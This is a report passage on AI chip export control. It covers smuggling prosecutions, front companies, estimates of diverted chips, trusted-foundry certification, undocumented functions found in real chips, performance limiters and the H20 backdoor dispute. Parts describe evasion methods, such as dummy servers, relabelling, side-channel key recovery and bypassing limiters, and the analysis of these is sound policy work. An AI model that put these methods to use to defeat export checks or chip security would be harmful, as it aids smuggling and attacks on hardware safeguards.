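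The largest of these cases began in March 2026 with charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in South-East Asia order servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the conspirators allegedly wrote false documents naming the South-East Asian company as the end user.

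That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said publicly how much of that total reached China, but they say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

The alleged cover-up is more relevant to end-use verification than the false orders are. Super Micro planned to audit the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, but the real servers were already in China by then. The conspirators filled the warehouse with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the servers, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

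An inspector who counted the boxes and compared the serial numbers with the invoice could have found nothing wrong. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the fraud. Asking each chip for a signed reply, a method covered in "Checking a chip's identity and location after export", might have exposed it too. Neither method requires much expertise, and both work because they test the machine itself rather than records such as the serial number on a sticker.

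Only Sun has been convicted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, with sentencing due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. On 8 December, prosecutors announced a new indictment in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that the new defendant owns a business that supplies parts for Chinese missiles and radars, and that the alleged conspiracy now involves a company called Megaspeed. Sun's plea makes the government's account of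 the dummy servers more credible, but it does not prove the case against anyone else.

A smaller case has already produced two convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. According to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*, prosecutors said that the group falsified shipping papers, misdescribed the goods and hid the real recipients, and that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The smugglers relabelled the chips "SANDKYAN", according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*.

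According to court papers cited by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The customer on record was a Texas company, and only someone who could see both payments would have known that another buyer was providing the money.

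Other cases have not gone beyond charges. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). In a March 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the accused had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). If so, screening worked in that case, at least for Nvidia's direct sales.

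### Licensed buyers with empty offices

Smugglers avoid the licensing system, but buyers who go through it can also be hard to identify. In November 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation of Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had approved to buy or handle H200s. The article, published in Turkish translation as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher 2026), begins at the registered address of a company called New Matrix, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The reporters found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling.

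New Matrix was 17 months old and had permission to build H200s into AI servers. Its building's directory didn't list it, and the park's management office had no record of it, according to a summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Corporate records link two of its main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the reporters.

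In September, the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at the address of another approved company, Maginfra. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List. Some other approved companies have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. In all, the department has approved about two dozen Chinese companies, including well-known ones such as Baidu and BYD.

An empty office is weak evidence by itself, since a young company might register one address and work at another. The newspaper's findings are also not a ruling that anyone broke the law. The ownership links are more serious because they suggest that a listed company could get chips under another name. Tom's Hardware reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper of "a ton of concerns" about due diligence at the department and Nvidia. BIS replied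 that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026.

An officer who visited New Matrix's address for an end-use check would presumably have rated the company "unverified", but nobody has said publicly whether BIS sent an officer before the approval. A visit would have cost very little compared with the value of the chips, since approved firms can have quotas of tens of thousands of chips.

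Nvidia responded that China had strictly limited H200 imports. Times of AI connects this with a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. If that number is right, a very large stock of chips has left the United States without reaching a data centre. Inspectors can learn little about chips in a warehouse from an approval that names an end user somewhere else.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

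Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The guilty pleas have since shown that chips were diverted, but the scale of smuggling remains uncertain.

Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, Feldgoise told Tavenner. Together they give a minimum. To get from there to a total, researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. If D is the number of chips in known schemes and h is the hidden share of all smuggling, then

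total = D ÷ (1 − h).

Suppose the known schemes involved 100,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the total is 200,000. If 90 per cent is hidden, it is 1 million, and at 95 per cent it is 2 million. The estimate is most sensitive to the hidden share when that share is high, which is also when investigators have the least evidence about it. Known cases may also be atypical, because investigators are probably more likely to notice schemes that are large, careless or reported by an insider. A model based on known cases could therefore misjudge the number of small, careful schemes.

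The estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 depends heavily on undetected smuggling, as a rough comparison shows. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 50,000 chips. Even if all of them went to China, this very large case would account for only about a ninth of the estimate.

China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Most of such a gap can have an innocent cause. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The figures also include ordinary servers, which need no licence.

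Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines. The researchers estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices are good evidence that expensive AI servers are entering China through those countries, but they do not identify the chips or show whether the sellers had licences.

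From their data, the same analysts estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips. This can't be compared directly with the older estimate of 450,000, because the period and method differ and part of the data is private, but it suggests that the older estimate is not obviously too high.

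Some routes run through the United States. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in America had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

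The US Defense Department has relied on certified suppliers for much longer than BIS has. As chip production moved abroad, the department worried that an adversary could tamper with chips for weapons and intelligence equipment. In 2003, it adopted a strategy for obtaining sensitive chips from vetted sources. In 2004, it and the National Security Agency started the Trusted Foundry programme by contracting with IBM for access to the company's American factories.

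A department laboratory, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, later began to accredit other suppliers. A company can now seek accreditation to design, fabricate, package, test or broker chips, or to make masks, the templates that carry the layout onto the wafer. Since 2012, department policy has required custom military chips for critical systems to come from accredited suppliers.

Accreditation is far more demanding than a place on one of the BIS lists. Assessors look at who owns the company, whether the site and its staff have security clearances, and how the company stores and transfers design files and parts. The supplier has to maintain a chain of custody, prevent anyone from modifying the chips, protect the designs from reverse engineering, and show that it can keep up the supply.

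These checks cover people and procedures, and the department defines trust in terms of their integrity. Accreditation does not involve searching each finished chip for extra circuits. No hardware trojan in a chip from an accredited supplier seems to have been publicly reported, which is mildly reassuring, though a well-made one might have gone unnoticed.

The programme's main difficulty was economic. A leading-edge factory costs many billions of dollars and has to run at high volume to pay for itself, while the Defense Department buys only around 1 per cent of the world's chips, often in small batches. The department could not keep such a factory in business or persuade a commercial one to reorganise around security clearances. For a decade, it depended on IBM alone for its most advanced trusted chips.

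IBM was losing money on manufacturing and handed its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. GlobalFoundries is based in the United States, but the government of Abu Dhabi owned it, so the department needed special arrangements to keep the supply trusted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that year that future access was uncertain. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel to develop the most advanced chips. It could not have made an H200, which TSMC builds on a process at least two generations ahead of anything GlobalFoundries offers.

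The department therefore had to choose between a certified factory and a modern one. The programme also did not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the chips the military uses. Security clearances offer limited protection against insiders who hold them.

Around 2020, defence officials began to promote a "zero trust" approach to chips, along with "quantifiable assurance". They wanted to assume that any supplier might be compromised and to collect evidence about the product throughout production. For example, a designer can record a digital fingerprint of the layout file so that anyone can detect later changes. Laboratories can then measure sample chips or take images of their circuits and compare them with the design, using methods covered in "Experiments in finding hidden circuits". In 2022, the National Security Agency published guidance for programmable chips with three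 levels of assurance, which require more protection where a failure would do more harm.

Comparing a chip with a trustworthy design allows the department, in principle, to use a factory it doesn't control. Unlike accreditation, this requires someone to provide the design. The department can demand the files for a chip it commissioned, but an export official examining an H200 would need them from Nvidia.

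Accreditation has continued alongside the newer approach. In 2023, the department gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion for secure chips. Accreditation keeps strangers away from the design, and there is little reason to give it up for older processes, where a trusted factory exists and the volumes are manageable.

### What certification contributes

Reliable records narrow down who could have tampered with a chip, but anyone could have handled a chip with a SANDKYAN label. This matters to a Chinese buyer too, because a smuggler's warehouse would be a convenient place for an intelligence agency to replace firmware or alter a server board.

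Certification also makes someone responsible. Prosecutors can bring charges over a false end-user statement even if they can't find the chips, and one of the counts in the Super Micro case is conspiracy to defraud the United States. The threat of a $1 billion fine gives a foundry reason to question its customers. It may also make companies more cautious than the law requires, as when TSMC cut off other firms after the Sophgo affair.

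Records help investigators even when some are false, because smugglers rarely control all of them. TSMC still had Sophgo's design on file, Hsu's bank had a record of the transfers, and Chinese customs recorded the expensive servers from Malaysia. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a Chinese data centre back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte.

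Liability is weaker where the responsible party is out of reach. US prosecutors say Chang is still a fugitive, and the compute governance researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies in smuggling schemes disappear after relabelling and re-exporting the chips. Following a paper trail also takes time. By the time TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, Huawei had enough dies for years of production at its 2024 rate.

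## Undocumented functions found in genuine chips

In the smuggling and front-company cases, the records were false, but the chips were probably what they seemed. In four well-known cases since 2012, researchers instead found that a genuine chip from a known maker could do something its ordinary documentation omitted or only partly described. None of the four was an AI chip, but AI chip designers need the same kinds of test and debug features.

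### A secret key in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. The American company Actel developed it, and Microsemi, also American, bought Actel in 2010. The chip was used in weapons, flight controls and nuclear power plants. A customer's configuration can be worth stealing, so Actel advertised that nobody could read it back out of the chip "via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is the standard port for testing and programming chips.

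In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported that the ProASIC3 had a way to read back its configuration, locked with a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key could also rewrite protected memory or permanently damage the chip.

The two researchers started with Actel's own design software, whose output files contained many of the commands the chip accepts. They then tried the remaining commands through the JTAG port and looked for signs of a response. One unknown command required a key. To recover it, they measured tiny changes in the chip's power consumption as it processed right and wrong guesses. They estimated that this would have taken about 2,000 years with standard equipment. It took about a day with their own, more sensitive sensor, and they estimated that the whole search took two weeks.

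Actel was already marketing production versions of the chip in 2007, so chips with the function had been on sale for about five years. Skorobogatov and Woods found it in every other Actel product they analysed. It was part of the silicon, so no update could remove it.

They called it a backdoor and said Actel had put it there deliberately. Their evidence of intent is good, because the function was part of the chip's security scheme and Actel's design software contained traces of it. But Actel could have added it without hostile intent, since manufacturers need to examine faulty chips that customers return, and a test mode protected by a key is a natural way to do that. Microsemi described the function as a facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the advertising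 had told customers that no such access existed.

The finding also met some scepticism. The security writer Bruce Schneier titled his post about it *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). Slashdot's *Backdoor Found In China-Made US Military Chip?* pointed out that nobody else had confirmed the claim and that Skorobogatov was trying to sell the scanning technology. The full paper came out a few months later with much more detail, but nobody seems to have independently replicated the finding. The traces in Actel's software make the American designer a far more likely source than the Chinese factory in the headlines.

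### The VIA C3's second set of instructions

A processor normally stops ordinary programs from accessing the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2001 the Taiwanese company VIA launched the C3, a low-power processor for PCs, cash machines and industrial equipment. The C3 had a second set of instructions that bypassed the kernel's protection, so a program that used them could read and change anything in memory.

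The security researcher Christopher Domas presented the function at a conference in 2018. He explained in *GOD MODE unlocked* (2018) that he found the first clue in patents. He then ran automated tests that fed the processors huge numbers of candidate instructions, most of which did nothing or crashed the machine. After three weeks, he had collected 15 gigabytes of logs and found the instructions he was looking for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs*.

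The feature was only partly hidden. VIA's datasheet mentioned it and explained how to enable it. *The VIA ALTINST instruction*, a software developer's note from Zydis, describes the entry instruction as officially documented and the instruction set behind it as undocumented. Microsoft evidently knew about the feature, because the Windows kernel switched it off at start-up. Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'* reports that Domas conceded the point about documentation but argued that the danger came from the default setting. Enabling the feature should have required kernel privileges, he said, but it was already on in some systems. VIA had not issued a statement at the time.

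In the notes that accompany his *project:rosenbridge* tools, Domas writes that VIA probably created the function in good faith for embedded products and left it on by accident. Later processors don't have it. On this evidence, the C3 had a legitimate feature with a bad default setting and an incomplete manual. Domas also warns that his detection tool would miss the function if a maker had changed it even slightly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to screen chips for known hidden functions.

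### Unused registers in Apple's chips

Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign against iPhones, and its victims included employees of the Russian security company Kaspersky. The attackers chained several software flaws to gain control of a phone's memory. Apple's hardware still protected the most sensitive parts of the kernel, but the attackers bypassed that protection using an undocumented function of the chip.

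In *Operation Triangulation*, Kaspersky's Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) traced the function to a group of registers, the small storage locations through which software controls hardware. By writing to them in the right way, the attackers could change protected memory, bypassing the usual check. Larin found no use of these registers in Apple's firmware, in the files that describe each device's hardware, or in the public source code. When he tried to access them, the graphics coprocessor crashed, which helped to show which part of the chip they belonged to.

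The exploit worked on five generations of iPhone chip, from the A12 to the A16, and Larin found the same function in the M1 chip used in Macs. The A12 went on sale in 2018, so customers had owned chips with the function for about five years.

Each write to the function had to include a short code calculated from a table that appeared nowhere else, and Kaspersky at first took this code for a secret hash guarding the function. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code, the kind that memory circuits use to detect and repair flipped bits. Larin and colleagues then concluded that the function gave direct access to the chip's cache, its fast working memory. The function is therefore more likely to be an engineering tool than a planted backdoor, because memory circuits need such codes anyway.

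How the attackers learned about the iPhone's hidden hardware feature is still unknown. They might have found it by experiment, but they would have had to work out the purpose, location and order of use of several unlabelled registers. They might also have learned of it through a leak or an accidental publication. According to BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature*, Russian officials blamed the US National Security Agency without offering evidence, and Kaspersky could not attribute the attack to anyone. Apple denied ever working with a government to put a backdoor into a product.

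Apple fixed the problem by having the operating system block access to the registers. Apple obscured the labels in the fix, so outsiders learned little about what the registers were for. The circuit is still in every affected phone, and the owner relies on Apple's software to block access to it.

### The ESP32's debug commands

The ESP32 is a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip made by the Shanghai company Espressif and used in a vast number of household gadgets. In March 2025 the Spanish security firm Tarlogic announced that it had found a backdoor in the chip, but it withdrew the word "backdoor" within days.

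Tarlogic's researchers found proprietary commands that could read and write the memory of the chip's Bluetooth controller, which operates the radio. CNX Software (2025) describes them as commands typically used for debugging, and notes Tarlogic's concern that they could help an attacker hide malicious code in a device. According to All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway*, the press release claimed there was a backdoor, but the conference presentation did not.

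The dispute was mostly about who could send the commands. Espressif's Jain (2025) explains in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* that Bluetooth software has two layers, an upper one called the host and a lower one called the controller, which takes instructions from the host. The undocumented commands go from the host to the controller. Espressif replied that nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet, and that a chip working on its own, as many ESP32s do, doesn't expose them. *ESP32 backdoor found and verified* (2025), a user forum thread, quotes these points along with a promise to remove the commands in a software update. An attacker would already need control of the host, and the commands would add fairly little to what they could then do.

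Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) summarises a critique by the researcher Xeno Kovah, who noted that the ESP32's undocumented commands were in a publicly available copy of the chip's built-in code and that vendor-specific commands are a normal part of Bluetooth. The commands had drawn little attention for more than eight years after the chip went on sale in 2016. "Debug feature that the maker forgot to document" describes them well, but they still received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27840*.

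### How the functions came to light

Nobody has shown that any of these functions was planted for sabotage or espionage. Two were probably debug or test features, the ESP32's almost certainly was one too, and the C3's was a partly documented product feature. This should not reassure buyers much, because attackers used Apple's registers as effectively as they could have used a planted backdoor. An accurate certificate of origin would have made no difference in any of the four cases.

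The researchers all worked with finished chips and whatever software or documents they could get, without the maker's design files. Kaspersky found the registers in Apple's chips because someone had already used them against its staff.

Four cases can't show how common such functions are. Researchers tend to find functions they can reach with commands, and they would be much less likely to find one that responds only to a rare combination of data. Makers also leave many settings undocumented without scandal. Kogler, Weber and colleagues describe a "plethora" of undocumented or sparsely documented control registers in modern processors in *Finding and Exploiting CPU Features using MSR Templating*. A processor can have several hundred control registers of up to 64 bits each, so 400 registers could hold up to 25,600 bits. Undocumented bits are therefore easy to find, and most of the work is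 discovering what they do.

### One die, several products

Disabled capacity is a more ordinary matter. Few large dies come out of the factory without a defect, so makers openly sell them with some units switched off. The H200 is itself an example. The full design of its die has 144 processing units, and Nvidia sells the chip with 132 of them enabled. If someone could turn on the other 12 at the same speed, the TPP would rise from 15,832 to

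15,832 × 144 ÷ 132 ≈ 17,270,

which is still below the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Many of the disabled units are presumably defective anyway.

A limit can sit in several places, and its location largely determines whether anyone can reverse it.

| Where the limit is | What would reverse it |
|---|---|
| A part that the factory left out, such as a memory stack | Rebuilding the package |
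| A fuse that directly disconnects a unit | Altering the silicon, which is rarely practical |
| A fuse that the chip reads at start-up | A debug mode that overrides the reading, if there is one |
| Signed firmware | New firmware from the maker, a stolen signing key or a flaw in the signature check |
| The driver, the software through which the computer controls the chip | A different driver |

Buyers have re-enabled disabled parts of chips before. In 2009 AMD sold some four-core processors as two- and three-core models, and owners found that certain motherboards could turn the disabled cores back on. Some of those cores were faulty and caused crashes. About a year later, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card discovered that firmware from the more expensive HD 6970 turned on the disabled units in many early cards. In 2010 Intel offered a $50 code that unlocked extra features in a cheap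 Pentium, and it now lets customers pay to activate some functions of its server processors after purchase.

Fuses are the safest choice for an export limit, but an outsider can't easily tell a real fuse from a setting that only looks permanent. In the ProASIC3, Skorobogatov and Woods found registers whose factory-set values appeared to be locked, and every attempt to change them failed. Once the researchers had the secret key, they could change many of those registers and the factory memory behind them.

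US rules once addressed this directly. The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market with slower links, and said that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. A year later BIS removed the transfer-rate test, including the words about programming.

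The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rules, is a harder case. 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle, puts its performance at 15 to 30 per cent of the H100's. The lower figure matches the specifications, which list about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second for the H20 and 989 trillion for the H100. The H20's TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368. But the chip reportedly has 78 active processing units, 59 per cent of the H100's 132, so missing units explain only part of the cut. Each remaining unit must be running at roughly a quarter of its normal rate for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

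The mechanism that restricts the rate matters a good deal to an exporting state, because without it 78 units would have a TPP of about 9,350, almost twice the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained publicly whether the restriction is in fuses or firmware, and nobody appears to have reported lifting it. The lack of such reports is mildly reassuring, given how many Chinese engineers have had both the chips and a reason to try.

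### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to restrict what buyers could do with a chip after buying it. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, and gamers couldn't get them. Nvidia designed its new GeForce RTX 3060 to recognise the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, and to roughly halve the mining speed without slowing games.

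An Nvidia spokesman said that the limit depended on the chip and the card's firmware as well as the driver. The three carried out a secure handshake, each confirming that the others were genuine, and this was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

In March Nvidia released a test driver for developers that removed the limit. The company said the driver had inadvertently included code meant for internal use that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies.

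The handshake presumably worked as designed. It checked whether the driver came from Nvidia, and this one did. A check of origin could not catch the mistake, which was in what the genuine driver did. A government that used a similar limit would be relying on the maker never to publish the wrong file.

Nvidia released revised cards with a stronger limiter, but by May 2022 independent developers had written mining software that bypassed that too. In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, Nvidia removed the limit with an ordinary driver update. Both the mining software and the driver update changed the performance of chips already in people's homes.

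The limiter also shows that a chip can treat one workload differently from others, as it would have to do to cheat on a benchmark. Nvidia announced this function, but a maker could use much the same technique for a hidden one.

### China's accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. The US government had recently allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the chip to China after a ban of about three months.

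Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. As support, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. The statement does not name the experts, and neither does Yicai's report, *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

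Neither point is evidence about the H20. A proposal to require a tracking feature suggests, if anything, that lawmakers thought the chips lacked one, or at least that nobody was using it for export control. The experts may have been the think-tank researchers who had written about off-switches for AI chips. Their work could show that Nvidia was able to build an off-switch, but not that it had built one into the H20.

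The suspicion was still understandable, because days earlier the White House had published an AI plan that recommended using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably take "existing" to mean that some chips already had such features.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber. The post, addressed to Washington as much as Beijing, denied that Nvidia's chips had kill switches and argued that no government should require them, because a secret control would eventually fall into the wrong hands. It distinguished such controls from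 monitoring and update software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent.

Nvidia's denial is broad and unambiguous, and the company, which sells chips worldwide, would suffer badly if someone proved it false. Nvidia also had a strong interest in making the denial, since the H20 accounted for 80 per cent of its revenue in China, according to 德正. The post contains no test results, design documents or list of the chip's debug and management functions.

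The accusation then grew, with little new detail. In August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that the H20 could contain a hardware backdoor for remote shutdown, according to Samaa TV's *Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The post also called the chip outdated and bad for the environment, which suggests that security wasn't the account's only concern. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using H20s, especially for government work. Ten days later Huang repeated that the chip had no backdoor.

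Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, and Geopolitechs describes growing scepticism about the H20 after US officials publicly dismissed it as fourth-rate. The purchasing advice therefore doesn't prove that the regulator had found something, though the accusation could still be true.

Neither side seems to have offered technical evidence since. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes Chinese demands for checks on Nvidia's chips, but the regulator has published no results. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* called the summons an early supervisory step rather than a formal investigation. The American memory maker Micron failed a full security review in 2023, which shut its products out of critical Chinese infrastructure, but the regulator gave the public almost no detail in that case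 either.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's post compared proposals for kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in 1993. Clipper scrambled calls so that eavesdroppers couldn't understand them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it, but investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

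To let police decrypt calls, the Clipper chip sent a block of data at the start of each call containing the call's encrypted key. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was too short. It had only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the block would be useless to the police. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the scheme within a few years.

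NVIDIA writes that the flaws "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". This describes Blaze's result loosely, since he found a way for users to escape government access, not for criminals to listen in. The result supports NVIDIA's argument less well than the post implies, although the control was hardly a success if its targets could evade it.

The government also announced Clipper's access route and explained its purpose, and buyers could refuse the chip. The comparison is therefore relevant to whether Congress should require off-switches, but not to whether the H20 secretly contained one.

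The outside review of Clipper is less well known than the rest of the story, but closer to Nvidia's problem. The chip's encryption method was classified, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. The government invited five outside experts to examine the method, and in July 1993 they reported no significant risk of a shortcut that would break it. They were probably right, but their report did not cover the access scheme around the method, where Blaze found a flaw a year later.

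### What could have settled the dispute

China had the easier task, because a single working demonstration would have been enough to prove its claim. Its engineers could have sent the alleged shutdown signal to an H20 in a laboratory and published the details so that others could repeat the test. Several governments and many companies own chips of the same generation and would have had good reason to check. Kaspersky took this approach with Apple's registers, and an outsider improved on its explanation within two weeks.

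Unexplained network traffic would have been weaker but still useful evidence. An H20 is a processor on a server board and isn't sold with its own radio, so a tracking function would normally have to send its reports through the server's network connection. A laboratory could record everything the machine sent and look for messages that didn't come from any known software. Finding none would not rule out a tracking function, which might report only on request.

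A buyer can also limit the danger without knowing whether the chips have hidden functions. If a data centre blocks all connections that its operator hasn't approved, a remote command is much less likely to reach the chips. This wouldn't stop a function that acts on a timer, or one hidden in a firmware update that the operator installs.

No single demonstration could have proved that the H20 had no hidden functions, for reasons set out in "Why testing cannot prove that a function is absent". Nvidia could have made its denial more persuasive by giving inspectors a complete list of the chip's debug and management functions, showing how each one is locked, and letting them read the firmware's source code under supervision. The list would have been especially useful because any unlisted function that inspectors later found would have counted heavily against the company.

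From 2010, a centre in Banbury, paid for by Huawei and overseen by British officials, examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment for security problems. In 2018 its oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Inspectors of an H20 would have the same problem with its firmware, and would also have to show that the silicon matched the design files.

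## Why testing cannot prove that a function is absent

Nvidia could not prove by testing that the H20 had no off-switch, because showing that a chip does not respond to one command leaves every other possible command untested. Officials who want to enforce a performance limit have a similar but milder problem.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose a laboratory runs a benchmark on an H200 and measures 1,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. The chip can evidently do at least that much, so its TPP is at least 12,000. A licence needs the opposite kind of statement, that the chip can do no more than a certain amount, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's TPP ceiling of 21,000 for H200s going to China. The quantities line up as

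measured rate ≤ true maximum ≤ permitted maximum.

The benchmark shows that the chip can run at least as fast as the measured speed, but the licence depends on whether the chip's true maximum speed is within the permitted maximum. A measurement above the permitted maximum would prove a violation, but one below it doesn't show how much faster the chip could run.

In practice, better benchmarks bring a chip's measured speed closer to its true maximum. If many skilled engineers have tried to speed up a chip and all reached about the same speed, the true maximum is probably not much higher. Their failure to go faster is much weaker evidence that the chip has no function triggered by a secret command, because someone tuning a matrix multiplication is unlikely to find the command by accident.

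### The 64-bit trigger

A chip could be designed to shut down when one particular 64-bit number appears in a certain register. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A tester who tries a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A full day of random testing at that rate has roughly one chance in 210,000 of finding the right number.

The time depends very strongly on the length of the trigger:

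| Length of trigger | Time to try every value at a billion a second |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²² years |

The figure of 585 years is for a single chip. If every copy contains the same function, testers can divide the numbers among many chips, and 100,000 chips would finish in about two days. A 64-bit trigger is therefore not quite safe from a government with a large data centre. But each extra bit doubles the search and requires only a few more logic gates, so the attacker can easily make the search impractically long.

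The calculation also assumes that the tester knows which register matters and would notice the effect. A chip that shut down a week after receiving the number would pass the test.

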